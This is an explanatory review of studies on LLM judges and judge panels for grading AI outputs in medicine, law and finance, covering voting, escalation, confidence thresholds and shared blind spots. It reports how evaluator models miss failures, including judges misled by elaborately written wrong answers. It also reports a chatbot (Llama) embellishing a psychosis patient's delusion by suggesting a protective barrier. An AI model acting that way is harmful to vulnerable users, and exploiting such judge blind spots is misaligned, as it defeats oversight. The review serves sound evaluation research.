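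On summaries from the system built on GPT-4o, the panel's kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.81, while a single physician's average kappa with the majority of the other six was 0.67. The difference was 0.15 before rounding, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.29. The panel may have been better than one physician, but the interval includes zero, so the test doesn't establish it. Grolleau and colleagues set out to show only that the panel was at most 0.10 worse than a physician, and these results are good evidence for that.

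The result is weaker for the other system, built on DeepSeek-R1. The panel's kappa was 0.75, which is 0.02 above a single physician's, and the interval for that difference runs from −0.11 to 0.15. The lower end is slightly beyond the 0.10 margin. An interval that wide would normally correspond to a P value of about 0.04, not the reported less than 0.001.

It is also unclear whether the panel beat the best single judge. Grolleau and colleagues write that the panel agreed with physicians substantially more than any individual judge did, but in the caption of the figure showing the individual results, they claim only that it beat most of them. A smaller panel of Claude 3.5, Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-R1 also passed the test against a single physician, so a team using a panel for this task would probably not need ten members.

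The physicians do much of the clinical work in advance by deciding which facts matter, and the judges only check the summary against those facts. This makes the task easier to automate, but the judges can't catch the omission of an important fact that no physician listed, or an invented dose elsewhere in the summary. The panel also looked for contradictions of the listed facts. In one case it flagged a summary that described a patient's move from fondaparinux to apixaban, two blood thinners, as if treatment were just starting. But the seven physicians' verdicts covered only whether facts were present, so the kappa of 0.81 doesn't measure how reliably the panel finds contradictions.

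A narrow task doesn't guarantee that voting will help. Philipp and colleagues' judges also had a reference answer to compare with. The researchers tried all 57 possible panels of three, five or seven judges from a pool of seven. The best panel had five members and a kappa of 0.6947, compared with 0.6936 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.057 to 0.058. The comparison favored the panel, because the researchers chose it using the same 200 questions they scored it on. The panel's other four members had kappas between 0.54 and 0.60, so they probably outvoted Gemini 3 Flash about as often when it was right as when it was wrong.

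### Judging what a careful clinician would accept

One study lets us compare the two kinds of task using the same judges and outputs. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) adapted 16 messages from published descriptions of patients with psychosis and collected replies from four chatbots. They wrote seven yes/no questions about each reply with psychologists and psychiatrists, such as whether it validated a delusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen and Kimi K2 answered the questions separately, and the majority answer was the panel's verdict.

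Over all seven questions, Gemini's kappa with the human verdicts was 0.75, Qwen's was 0.68 and Kimi's was 0.56. The panel's was 0.74, almost the same as Gemini's, but the panel took three times as many calls. The two human raters had a kappa of 0.80 with each other before they settled their disagreements. Neither rater had clinical training, so the models were compared with careful people following clinicians' criteria, not with clinicians.

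The average hides a large difference between questions. On whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, the panel's kappa was 0.97 and Gemini's was 1.00. On whether the reply encouraged or embellished the delusion, the panel's kappa was 0.34. It is usually easy to find a suggestion to see a doctor in a text, but much harder to decide whether a sympathetic reply embellishes a delusion. Some cases are still blatant. When one user claimed to have the power to grant wishes and to be under attack from green shadows, Llama suggested building a protective barrier.

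Voting didn't help with the harder question, embellishment. The panel did no better there than its weakest member, since no individual judge had a kappa below 0.34 on any of the seven questions. These are rough estimates, with only 64 replies per question, but a developer would hope for the opposite from a panel on a difficult safety criterion.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested another judgment of this kind, whether an answer is too confident given what the user hasn't said. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message from 50 health conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would acknowledge the gap, qualify its advice or ask a question. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians judged 50 of them without seeing the models' names or verdicts.

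The stricter clinician passed 52% of the replies and the more lenient one passed 70%. The four judges passed between 66% and 84%. All four were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both clinicians. The clinicians' kappa with each other was just 0.47, so whether a judge missed a failure often depends on which clinician is right.

The table uses the study's counts to show how many bad replies each judge and voting rule caught. It treats each clinician's verdicts in turn as the correct answers.

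| | Strict clinician: caught (of 24) | False alarms (of 26) | Kappa | Lenient clinician: caught (of 15) | False alarms (of 35) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 1 | 0.26 | 6 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 2 | 0.26 | 7 | 3 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 | 2 | 0.43 | 7 | 7 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15 | 2 | 0.55 | 10 | 7 | 0.45 |
| Three fail votes needed | 8 | 1 | 0.30 | 6 | 3 | 0.35 |
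| Two fail votes needed | 12 | 3 | 0.39 | 8 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Any-flag | 16 | 3 | 0.56 | 10 | 9 | 0.38 |

The any-flag rule, which Afrasyab calls "unanimity" because all four judges must pass a reply, did best by the stricter clinician's standard. But it caught only one more bad reply than Grok alone, raised one more false alarm and required four times as many calls. By the lenient clinician's standard, it caught the same number of bad replies as Grok and raised two more false alarms. The rules that required more than one fail vote did worse than Grok by both standards.

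All four judges passed eight of the 24 replies that the stricter clinician rejected. No voting rule could have caught those eight, so this panel could have detected at most 67% of the rejected replies. The eight made up about a quarter of the replies that the judges passed unanimously.

With 50 replies, the ranking of the rules is uncertain. The 95% interval for Grok's kappa with the stricter clinician runs from 0.30 to 0.77, and the interval for any-flag is almost the same. Cutting messages in half also produced some poor test items. Afrasyab reviewed the 33 distinct messages behind the 50 replies and found that 14 could still be answered and that 7 were rewriting or administrative requests. Removing the unsuitable items didn't make the judges look better, though. On the 28 replies where important clinical information really was missing, the average judge's pass rate was 29 percentage points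 higher than the human consensus, compared with 21 points on all 50. (That consensus includes Afrasyab's own ratings.)

The panel still had two advantages. Using GPT-5.5 as the only judge would have caught 7 of the 24 bad replies, compared with 16 under the any-flag rule. The panel also ranked the four models more consistently. Their order stayed the same whichever judge Afrasyab removed, whereas GPT-5.5 judging alone ranked itself second instead of third. The panel therefore protected against a bad choice of judge, but not against a lack of caution shared by all the judges.

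### When averaging hides the judge that is right

Many medical evaluations use scores instead of pass/fail verdicts, and a panel usually averages them. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues tested averaging in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), using GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 physician scores from seven studies. They compared Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 as single judges with the average of the three models' scores. They also trained their own judge, PrecepTron, by fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-32B on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task.

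The table shows how often each judge's score differed from the physicians' score by at most one point on a scale from 0 to 5, or by at most 10% of the maximum on other scales. The last column shows how often physicians agreed with one another by the same standard.

| Task | Best of the three judges | Average of the three | Trained judge | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for difficult published cases | 87% (GPT-5) | 83% | 92% | 92% |
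| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 68% (Gemini) | 44% | 61% | 67% |
| Treatment and management decisions | 84% (Claude) | similar to trained judge | 80% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 82% (Claude) | similar to trained judge | 81% | 77% |
| Emergency-department diagnoses | 91% (Claude) | similar to trained judge | 91% | 88% |

On the first two tasks, the panel's average was clearly worse than its best member because the other judges marked too harshly. On the 19-point rubric, physicians gave the responses 74% of the available marks on average, and so did Gemini. GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude gave 57%, so the average of the three judges was about 63%, 11 points below the physicians. On the difficult published cases, physicians gave 88% of the marks and the three judges gave 80%, 77% and 71%. All the judges were too harsh, so no weighted average of their scores could have matched the physicians'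 average.

The best judge changed with the task, so these results don't mean that a developer should simply pick the best one. Claude came first on three tasks but reached only 28% on the 19-point rubric, where the average of 44% would have been considerably better. As with Afrasyab's judges, the panel was better than an unlucky choice of judge and worse than a good one. A developer needs physicians' scores to tell a good choice from an unlucky one.

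The same scores can also train a judge. Training Qwen3-32B on 93 scored responses from two cases raised its agreement on the 19-point rubric from 46% to 61%, though Gemini was still better without training. On emergency diagnoses, training raised the share of close scores from 87% to 91% but lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60, so the gain is doubtful. Using the scores as examples in a prompt was less reliable. Five examples reduced the base model's agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%.

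A trained judge also inherits the standards of the physicians who supplied its labels, so if they were lenient, it will be too. But PrecepTron can run on a single large graphics processor in the hospital, so patient records don't have to go to outside companies, as they would with a panel of three commercial models.

The physicians' percentages in the table are only a rough benchmark. Buckley and colleagues calculated them on responses that at least two physicians had scored, but compared the judges with a final score that the physicians had often reconciled.

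### Correcting a panel that is too strict

LLM judges can be stricter than doctors. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, had pairs of specialists review 300 cases from a South African public hospital. A panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 then scored AI diagnoses against the specialists' conclusions. The judges' scores were about one point lower than the specialists' on a scale from 1 to 5.

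Bassett and colleagues corrected for this using 330 scores from the specialists. For each judge, they fitted a curve that converts its scores into the scores expected from specialists, without changing their order. This removed the average difference. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst AI models from 29% to 13%, because many corrected scores ended up near the top of the scale.

For a human comparison, another group of specialists rescored 30 of the AI diagnoses. Like the judges, they saw the original specialists' conclusions but not the patient records.

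| Weighted kappa with the original specialists | LLM panel | Second group of specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| List of alternative diagnoses | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The panel did at least as well as the second group on every measure, but these differences are uncertain because the human comparison covered only 30 cases. Agreement was low for both on patient safety, where a missed failure matters most. A panel can match a second opinion from specialists and still be a weak safeguard if the specialists don't agree on what is dangerous.

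This study also probably didn't need three judges to rank the AI models. The correlation between any two judges' rankings was at least 0.89, and all three judges put GPT-5.1 first and the hospital's own ward diagnoses last.

Senior doctors reviewed 20 cases in which the AI models' diagnoses differed most from the specialists', and overall they favoured the AI models. These cases were deliberately unusual, but they show that a judge that disagrees with an expert is not necessarily wrong.

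### Why the medical results conflict

Medical studies can seem to contradict one another because judges have to find a fact in some and decide what good care requires in others. In another comparison, Williams and colleagues tested five judges against clinicians on eleven criteria. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of the criteria, and panels improved agreement only slightly. This is consistent with the results of Reese and colleagues, who found 0.97 on one question and 0.34 on another about the same replies.

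The type of task helps explain how closely judges match experts, but it is less useful for explaining whether a panel beats its best member. Grolleau and colleagues and Philipp and colleagues both gave their judges something definite to check against, but only Grolleau and colleagues reported a clear gain from voting. Even on a checkable task, a panel needs judges of fairly similar quality who make different mistakes if it is to beat its best member.

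A developer should therefore test judges separately on each criterion. A judge that reliably detects a missing referral may be poor at detecting a dangerous treatment plan, and an average over both would hide this. Bokov and colleagues did this with a single judge, gpt-oss-120b. They used physicians' ratings to tune a separate instruction for each of nine criteria, with 80 cases for tuning and 30 for checking the result.

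Turning a broad judgment into several narrow checks can also make better use of a doctor's time. A hospital can have a doctor list what a discharge summary must contain and ask one LLM judge about each item, instead of asking a panel whether the summary is safe. The list contains the doctor's knowledge, so the judge doesn't have to supply it. Judgments that can't be written as a list will still need an expert.

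### Law: exam answers and expert graders

The evidence for panels is more encouraging in law, though most of it comes from grading exams. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on long answers to law exam questions from the University of Zurich. The judges had the professor's model answer and a detailed prompt refined by two legally trained researchers. Three legal experts independently scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their scores differed by an average of 1.95 points, and their weighted kappa was 0.49.

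The panel consisted of GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, and it used the lowest of their three scores. This is close to any-flag, because one low score is enough to lower the result. If the judges score an answer 8, 7 and 3, the average is 6, the median is 7 and the minimum is 3. The minimum is the most useful of these if the third judge gave a 3 because a cited statute doesn't exist, but the median is better if that judge misread the answer.

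For each expert in turn, Fan and colleagues checked whether the panel or the expert came closer to the average of the other two experts on each answer. The panel was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, a statistically significant advantage over all three experts.

Some single judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, also did better than the experts on this test, so a panel was not needed to pass it. The panel's clearest benefit was for researchers who wanted to use only open models, because the lower of Qwen3-32B's and DeepSeek-V3's scores also passed.

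The test favours cautious scoring. Suppose the three experts give an answer 3, 5 and 8, and a judge gives it 5. The judge is closer than the first expert to the average of the other two (1.5 points away against 3.5), closer than the third expert (1 point against 4), and level with the second. It would have done this well even if it gave every answer a 5. Fan and colleagues also found that the scores of several single judges correlated closely with the experts', so those judges were not merely choosing the middle of the scale. But a judge can still beat an individual expert on this test without understanding the law better.

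Taking the lowest score is a good rule only when the judges tend to be generous. Fan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as the most generous of four judges they examined more closely, which may be why the rule worked well for a panel that included it. The judges in Bassett and colleagues' study were already a point too strict, so taking the lowest score would have increased the error.

The strongest legal result for combining judges comes from *GradeLegal*, which compared 27 models' marks with examiners' marks on German law exams. According to Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, pooling several models matched the examiners more closely than any single model did, by up to 0.15 in weighted kappa, though the typical gain may be smaller. Agreement with the examiners was also much higher in public law than in criminal law, so a result from one area may not carry over to the other.

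Pooling helped here, although averaging did harm on two of Buckley and colleagues' medical tasks. One possible reason is that the models' errors on the German exams went in different directions and partly cancelled out, whereas the medical judges were mostly too harsh. A developer can use a few dozen expert marks to check whether some judges mark too high on average and others too low.

Human marks in law are noisy too. Zubaer and colleagues cite research in which many markers graded the same exam answers on a scale from 0 to 18, and the lowest and highest marks for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average. Two markers would usually differ by less, because the range grows with the number of markers. Even so, a single examiner's mark is a poor standard for choosing between LLM judges whose scores differ by a point or two.

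Zubaer and colleagues' own benchmark has 81 public-law cases and grades answers by the median score from a panel of three open models. As a basic check, they confirmed that the panel gave full marks to the reference solutions and zero to solutions written for a different case. Any usable judge should pass that check, so passing it is little evidence that the panel can grade the borderline answers on which examiners disagree.

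In law, changing what an LLM judge is asked may help more than adding judges, as it does in medicine. Zubaer and colleagues describe DeCE, a method that takes criteria from the reference answer and separately scores how much of an answer is correct and how much of the required content it covers. On a legal question-answering task, its scores correlated at 0.78 with experts' judgments, compared with 0.35 for a single overall score.

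### Finance: little direct evidence

There is little direct evidence from finance. The studies above compared LLM judges with doctors, lawyers and trained raters, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to financial advice, market analysis or compliance reviews.

The medical results at least suggest where a panel might struggle. Checking whether a letter to a client contains a required risk warning is much like checking whether a discharge summary contains a listed fact. One well-tested judge may be enough for that, and an exact text search may be better if the wording is fixed. Deciding whether an investment suits a retired client who will need the money in two years is closer to a clinical judgment. The judge has to detect what the letter omits, such as a penalty for early withdrawal, and several models may miss the same omission.

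Banks have long checked their models. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, guidance on model risk management. It predates LLM judges and has no rule about how many to use. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the knowledge, independence and influence to get a flawed model changed. It also described three parts of validation: examining whether a model's design is sound, monitoring it in use, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes.

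Comparing one judge with others on a panel is a form of benchmarking, which the guidance treated as part of monitoring. A large disagreement is a reason to investigate. But agreement between judges can't replace a comparison with outcomes or experts' verdicts, and each additional judge is another model to document and monitor.

Medical regulation also requires outside evidence. Philipp and colleagues note that the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation based on sufficient clinical evidence for the devices it covers, and that some clinical AI may also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. A high kappa between an LLM panel and physicians on a set of exam questions would not by itself meet the clinical evaluation requirement. Philipp and colleagues state that their results don't establish clinical safety.

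### How much testing a high-stakes claim needs

Even a perfect result on a small test is weak evidence that a judge rarely misses failures. If a judge or panel catches all $n$ bad outputs in a test, the lower end of the 95% interval for its true detection rate is

$$0.025^{1/n}$$

Afrasyab's stricter clinician rejected 24 replies. A judge that caught all 24 could still have a true detection rate as low as 86%. To support a claim of at least 95%, it would have to catch 72 out of 72, and for at least 99%, 368 out of 368. If 5% of outputs are bad, experts would have to label about 7,400 randomly sampled outputs to find 368 bad ones.

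A team can reduce that work by writing bad examples, but these may be easier to spot than real failures. The team can also focus on the few failures that would do serious harm and have experts collect past cases of each. A panel doesn't reduce the number of examples needed, because the same formula applies to its final verdict. For a hospital or bank with a limited budget, more expert labels will often be a better first purchase than more judges.

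## Adding judges only where they help

A developer doesn't have to use the same number of judges on every output. One judge can grade everything, and the developer can send only the doubtful outputs on to more judges, a reference check or a person. Researchers call this escalation. If the first judge is unsure about 15% of outputs and two more judges grade those, the average cost is

$$1 + 0.15 \times 2 = 1.3 \text{ calls per output}$$

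compared with 3 for a panel that grades everything.

The third judge often isn't needed either, because two matching verdicts already decide a majority vote of three. If the second judge agrees with the first on 60% of the escalated outputs, the average falls to 1 + 0.15 × 1.4 = 1.21 calls. Stopping early never changes the majority verdict, and it also works for a full panel, much as MagicSchool's repeated runs can stop at the first pass.

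Escalation can't fix mistakes the first judge makes confidently. In an invented example, a judge makes 120 errors on 1,000 outputs, 60 of them among the 150 outputs it is unsure about and 60 among the other 850. Running two more judges on the 150 unsure outputs takes 300 calls. If the majority vote is wrong on 45 of them, those calls remove 15 errors, or one for every 20 calls. Running the two judges on the other 850 would take 1,700 more calls and remove at most 60 errors, or one for every 28 calls. A good escalation trigger therefore selects outputs that the first judge is likely to get wrong and the next check is likely to get right.

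### The judge's own confidence

The simplest trigger for adding a second judge is the first judge's low confidence in its verdict. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with JEV, a commercial decision model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. They accepted JEV's verdict when its largest probability was above a threshold and otherwise asked GPT-6 Astra. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, and GPT-6 Astra cost $12.18.

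They fixed the threshold in advance and applied it to 1,610 new pairs of answers. GPT-6 had to judge only 31% of the pairs, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. This worked because JEV was about as accurate as GPT-6 when JEV was confident. On 3,744 items where JEV's probability was at least 0.9, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%.

The saving is smaller on harder pairs. JEV escalated 25% of pairs on RewardBench, which mostly tests ordinary preferences, but 65% on JudgeBench, which tests expert knowledge, mathematics and code. In a live test on two new sets of pairs, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. JEV and GPT-6 together had the same accuracy as GPT-6 alone, but JEV escalated 74% of the pairs, which saved only a quarter of the fee.

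GPT-6 was also the most expensive judge in the study, which makes the saving look larger. On a bigger set of 4,850 judgments, GPT-5.6 Sol alone was 1.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 and cost half as much. A developer could have got much of the same benefit by switching to a single judge that was better value.

Low confidence is a poor trigger for adding judges when something misleads the first judge without lowering its confidence. JEV's confidence predicted its errors less well when the wrong answer was written more elaborately. Li and colleagues found that every LLM judge they tried on long prose without a reference performed near chance but was still confident. They recommend setting the confidence threshold with about 100 labels from the developer's own task and leaving a margin for sampling error. That margin cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to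 about 5%.

Even a well-chosen threshold may not improve accuracy much, because the second judge often repeats the first one's mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, LLM judges repeated JEV's most confident errors 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. Sending those cases to an LLM judge would therefore have corrected very few of them. Combinations of JEV and an LLM judge beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, and more expensive LLM judges didn't raise that limit. Since the LLM judges cost 16 to 325 times as much as JEV, this kind of escalation is mainly a way to save money.

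### A guarantee for the accepted verdicts

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose the threshold so that the accepted verdicts come with a statistical guarantee. The developer picks a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and a tolerable chance that the guarantee fails, $\delta$. The method then finds a confidence threshold $\lambda$ for which

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

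holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

The method starts with a very high threshold and a set of human-labelled examples, about 500 in the main tests. It counts how often the judge disagrees with the human majority on examples above the threshold, then calculates the highest true disagreement rate compatible with that count. If that rate is below $\alpha$, the method tries a slightly lower threshold, and it stops at the first one that fails. Suppose $\alpha$ is 15% and $\delta$ is 10%. If the judge disagrees on 4 of the 40 examples above a threshold, the true rate could be as high as 19%, so the threshold fails. A threshold with 20 disagreements in 200 examples passes, because the upper limit is about 13%.

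With several judges, the method sets each later judge's threshold on the examples that all earlier judges declined, and it divides $\delta$ among the judges. If no judge is confident enough, the output gets no automatic verdict.

Jung and colleagues tested this on pairs of chat answers, using Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 77.8% of the pairs. With a target of 85% agreement, the three judges together met it in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data, and GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the verdicts. But 36.8% of the pairs got no verdict.

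The confidence score affects both coverage and cost. GPT-4's own probabilities overstated its agreement with people, so the researchers used "simulated annotators". They showed the judge a few examples of past choices, asked it to predict the next one, repeated this with different examples and averaged the predictions. With five simulated annotators, the three-judge system covered 63.2% of the pairs but cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one, it covered 60.9% and cost about a third less than GPT-4. The four extra annotators raised coverage by 2.3 points, which hardly justified more than quadrupling the cost.

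The guarantee depends on the labelled examples coming from the same mix of outputs that the judge will grade, so a developer has to check that they do. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by setting the thresholds on answers from some models and applying them to answers from others. The target still held about 91% of the time, but coverage fell to 55.4%. A new product feature or a new kind of user could change the mix much more.

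The method also assumes that disagreement tends to rise as confidence falls. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) points out that real confidence scores can depart from this pattern, and trains a separate model to rank outputs by how likely people are to agree with the judge. If the assumption doesn't hold, the result should mostly be lower coverage, because the search stops at the first threshold that fails.

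When failures are rare, the larger problem is that the guarantee covers agreement, and a judge can reach the required agreement by passing nearly everything. A developer worried about missed failures should apply the same test to the share of confident passes that are actually failures, with a limit much lower than 15%.

### Routing by type of output

A judge may be useful on only one kind of output, such as replies to dangerous requests. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use a labelled sample to decide which judges to call on everything, which to call on particular types of output, and which to drop. Their procedure has six steps:

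1. Label a sample of outputs and run every candidate judge on it.
2. Divide the outputs into types. The software has to know the type before it calls an extra judge, so a human label can't define it, but a topic tag or a classifier's result can.
3. Split the sample into parts for fitting, choosing judges and final testing. On LLMBar these parts had 209, 209 and 419 answer pairs.
4. Start with no judges. For each candidate, learn the average label for each pattern of verdicts from the fitting part, and measure on the second part how much the candidate reduces the squared error.
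5. Add the judge with the largest reduction. Repeat until no remaining judge reduces the error by more than 0.005.
6. Keep those judges and run the same search within each type of output.

A "complement" is a judge that reduces the error across all outputs, and the policy calls it every time. A "specialist" reduces the error on one type of output, and the policy calls it only for that type. A "copy" adds nothing to the current panel, however accurate it is alone.

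The table shows accuracy on the final test, averaged over ten random splits. The full panel had seven judges, except on MATH-500, where it had five.

| Dataset | Best single judge | Full panel | Routed policy | Calls per item (routed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (misleading answer pairs) | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.46 |
| GSM8K rationales (is the reasoning valid?) | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 2.90 |
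| JailbreakBench (is the reply safe?) | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.29 |
| RewardBench (preferences) | 96.8% | 96.2% | 96.6% | 1.80 |
| MATH-500 (is the answer right?) | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.70 |
| Arena100K (human votes on chats) | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.00 |

On Arena100K the procedure stopped after one judge. It did the same on the summary scores of SummEval, where using all seven judges raised the error from 0.045 to 0.060. On MATH-500 the full panel was best.

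The number of extra calls needed to correct a verdict differed greatly between these results. On LLMBar, the routed policy made 2.46 more calls per item than the single judge and was 5.1 points more accurate, or about 48 extra calls per net correction. On MATH-500, the full panel made four more calls per item than the single judge and was 1.4 points more accurate, or about 280 extra calls per net correction.

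The LLMBar result arose because the pattern method had too few labels for seven judges, not because seven judges provide less information than one. A weighted combination of all seven had a slightly lower error than the routed policy (0.180 compared with 0.188), but routing used half as many calls.

The stopping threshold also matters, and 0.005 is stricter on some benchmarks than on others. It is about 2% of the best single judge's error on LLMBar but 16% on RewardBench, where there is much less error to remove. On MATH-500, lowering the threshold to 0.001 added one judge on average and closed about 43% of the gap to the full panel's error. On LLMBar, raising it to 0.02 gave the best result of all, 74.4% accuracy with two calls per item. A developer should try several values on the labelled sample.

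It may also be hard to route live outputs this well. The LLMBar policy used the benchmark's record of how each pair was made, such as whether it was meant to mislead judges, and live outputs have no such record. The JailbreakBench test is more realistic because it routed replies by a GPT-4 safety classifier's result. Routing raised accuracy from 82.6% to 85.3%. The dataset already included the classifier's results, so the 2.29 calls don't include running it.

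Zhu, Xie and Rao found that the plans were unstable. When they built the policy with half as many labels, accuracy on LLMBar was about the same (73.7%), but only about a quarter of the assigned judges were also in the original set. Even the most frequent specialists appeared in only five or six of the ten splits. Several plans were probably about equally good, so a developer shouldn't read much into which judge becomes the specialist.

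The procedure reliably ignored redundant judges. When the researchers added four exact copies of one judge to the pool, the routed policy didn't change. A Dawid-Skene-style method counted the copies as extra evidence, and its error on LLMBar rose from 0.206 to 0.286.

### Escalating when judges disagree

Another option is to add judges when the initial judges disagree. This takes more grading than using a judge's confidence as the trigger, because at least two judges have to grade every output, but it doesn't depend on that confidence being reliable.

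Shu tested it on code, replacing one vote in a panel of seven with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. One vote can change the verdict only when the panel splits four to three, which happened on 16.2% of the programs. In one example, a program had to count the whole numbers with $n$ digits that start or end with 1. It correctly used the formula $18 \times 10^{n-2}$, but the panel rejected it four to three, and one judge gave a mistaken derivation of its own. The program passed the tests, and that result would have reversed the verdict.

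Using the test results instead of the majority verdict on these close votes raised the panel's overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. Using them on an equal number of randomly chosen programs raised it only to 82.7%, so it was worth targeting the close votes. Most of the panel's errors came on votes that weren't close, however, so even a perfect check of every close vote would have raised accuracy only to 88.6%, compared with 87.2% for the best single judge.

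Even when the vote wasn't close, the panel passed 39% of the faulty programs. There was also no reason in this study to save the tests for close votes, since running them took 0.05 seconds and a judge call took 5.7 seconds. Running a second check only when judges disagree makes more sense if that check is slow or expensive.

### Failures that every judge passes

If all the judges pass a bad output, there is no disagreement to trigger a second look. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how often this happens with factual claims by changing a number or a name in true statements. For example, they gave the release date of the film *Pacific Rim* as July 14, 2013, instead of July 12. Three small judges (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B) all accepted the false date.

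JuryProbe calculates two statistics from a labelled sample of bad claims. One is the average correlation between the judges' missed failures. The other, which the researchers call "lift", compares unanimous misses with the rate expected from independent judges:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{share of bad claims that all judges accept}}{m_1 \times m_2 \times m_3}$$

where $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are the judges' separate miss rates. For changed numbers, the correlation was 0.40 and the lift was 3.1. For changed names, they were 0.37 and 18.1.

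All three judges accepted 15.9% of the changed numbers, compared with about 5% expected from independent judges. They accepted only 3.1% of the changed names, but independent judges would have accepted less than 0.2%. These shares and lifts exclude claims that GPT-4o also failed to reject. A developer should look at the share as well as the lift (the ratio of actual to expected acceptance), because the lift was larger for names even though the judges missed a larger share of the numbers.

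When the same judges saw a trusted reference with each claim, they made no unanimous misses of either kind. Zhou and Lin then compared several rules for deciding when to fetch a reference. The table shows the results for changed numbers, per 300 claims, half of them false. The last column totals both rounds of judging.

| When the judges get a reference | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | References | Judge calls |
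|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 | 900 |
| When they disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 140 | 1,320 |
| When the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 151 | 1,354 |
| Always | 0% | 100% | 300 | 900 |

Fetching references only when the judges disagreed left all the unanimous misses in place. Checking every claim that the majority accepted removed them with only 11 more references, but it couldn't recover true claims that the panel had rejected. The two-stage rules only make sense when someone has to pay for each reference. If references are free, the last row is clearly best, and it takes fewer judge calls because there is no first round.

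References are worth less when failures are rarer. Suppose the error rates stayed the same but only 5% of claims were false. Most accepted claims would then be true, so most references would confirm a correct verdict. Checking every accepted claim would be worthwhile only if a reference cost less than about 3.7% of the harm from a missed failure for claims with changed numbers, and less than 1% for claims with changed names. If a missed failure costs $20, as in the customer-service example, those limits are about 75 cents and 19 cents.

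JuryProbe recommends checking accepted claims when the correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5 and the excess of unanimous misses is statistically significant. But this test rarely clears a panel on natural data. On CREAK, a set of common-sense claims written by people, it raised a warning in 8 of 10 splits, even though the panel accepted only 2.9% of the false claims. The warning was consistently absent only on artificial claims that contradicted themselves. A developer with affordable references could skip the test and check the claims the panel accepts.

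An all-clear can also become outdated. After the test had cleared the panel on the self-contradictory claims, the researchers replaced 10% of the false claims with ones in which a name had been changed. On a new sample with 95 false claims, the test raised the warning in only 3 of 10 splits, compared with 9 of 10 when the replacements had changed numbers instead.

### When the evidence has to be found

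These results assume a reference that someone already trusts. Zhou and Lin also tried using a simple keyword search to find references for scientific claims. It found a relevant sentence for only 30% of the false claims when it returned one sentence, and 44% when it returned three. Even so, the judges accepted only about 2% of false claims, down from 21.1%, but they also accepted fewer true claims, about 30%, down from 59.5%. They had to judge whether a claim was fully consistent with the retrieved text, and they probably rejected many claims because the text was about something else. A developer who measured only missed failures would think the search had worked well.

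A better approach may be to let the judge decline when the evidence doesn't help. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had small judges assess answers to factual questions, first from memory. If a judge was unsure, it tried again with the top three results of a web search. If it was still unsure, it gave no verdict. They set the threshold for being unsure at each step with a statistical bound much like the one in *Trust or Escalate*, so that errors among accepted verdicts should stay below a chosen limit.

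With its error rate limited to 20%, Qwen3-8B could judge 7% of one model's answers to Natural Questions from memory and 82% with the search. For answers from a stronger model, Llama-3.1-70B, the search raised Qwen3-8B's coverage only from 22% to 47%. An error rate of 20% is too high for many uses. With a 5% limit, none of the four judges could judge more than 1% of the answers to Natural Questions, even with the search.

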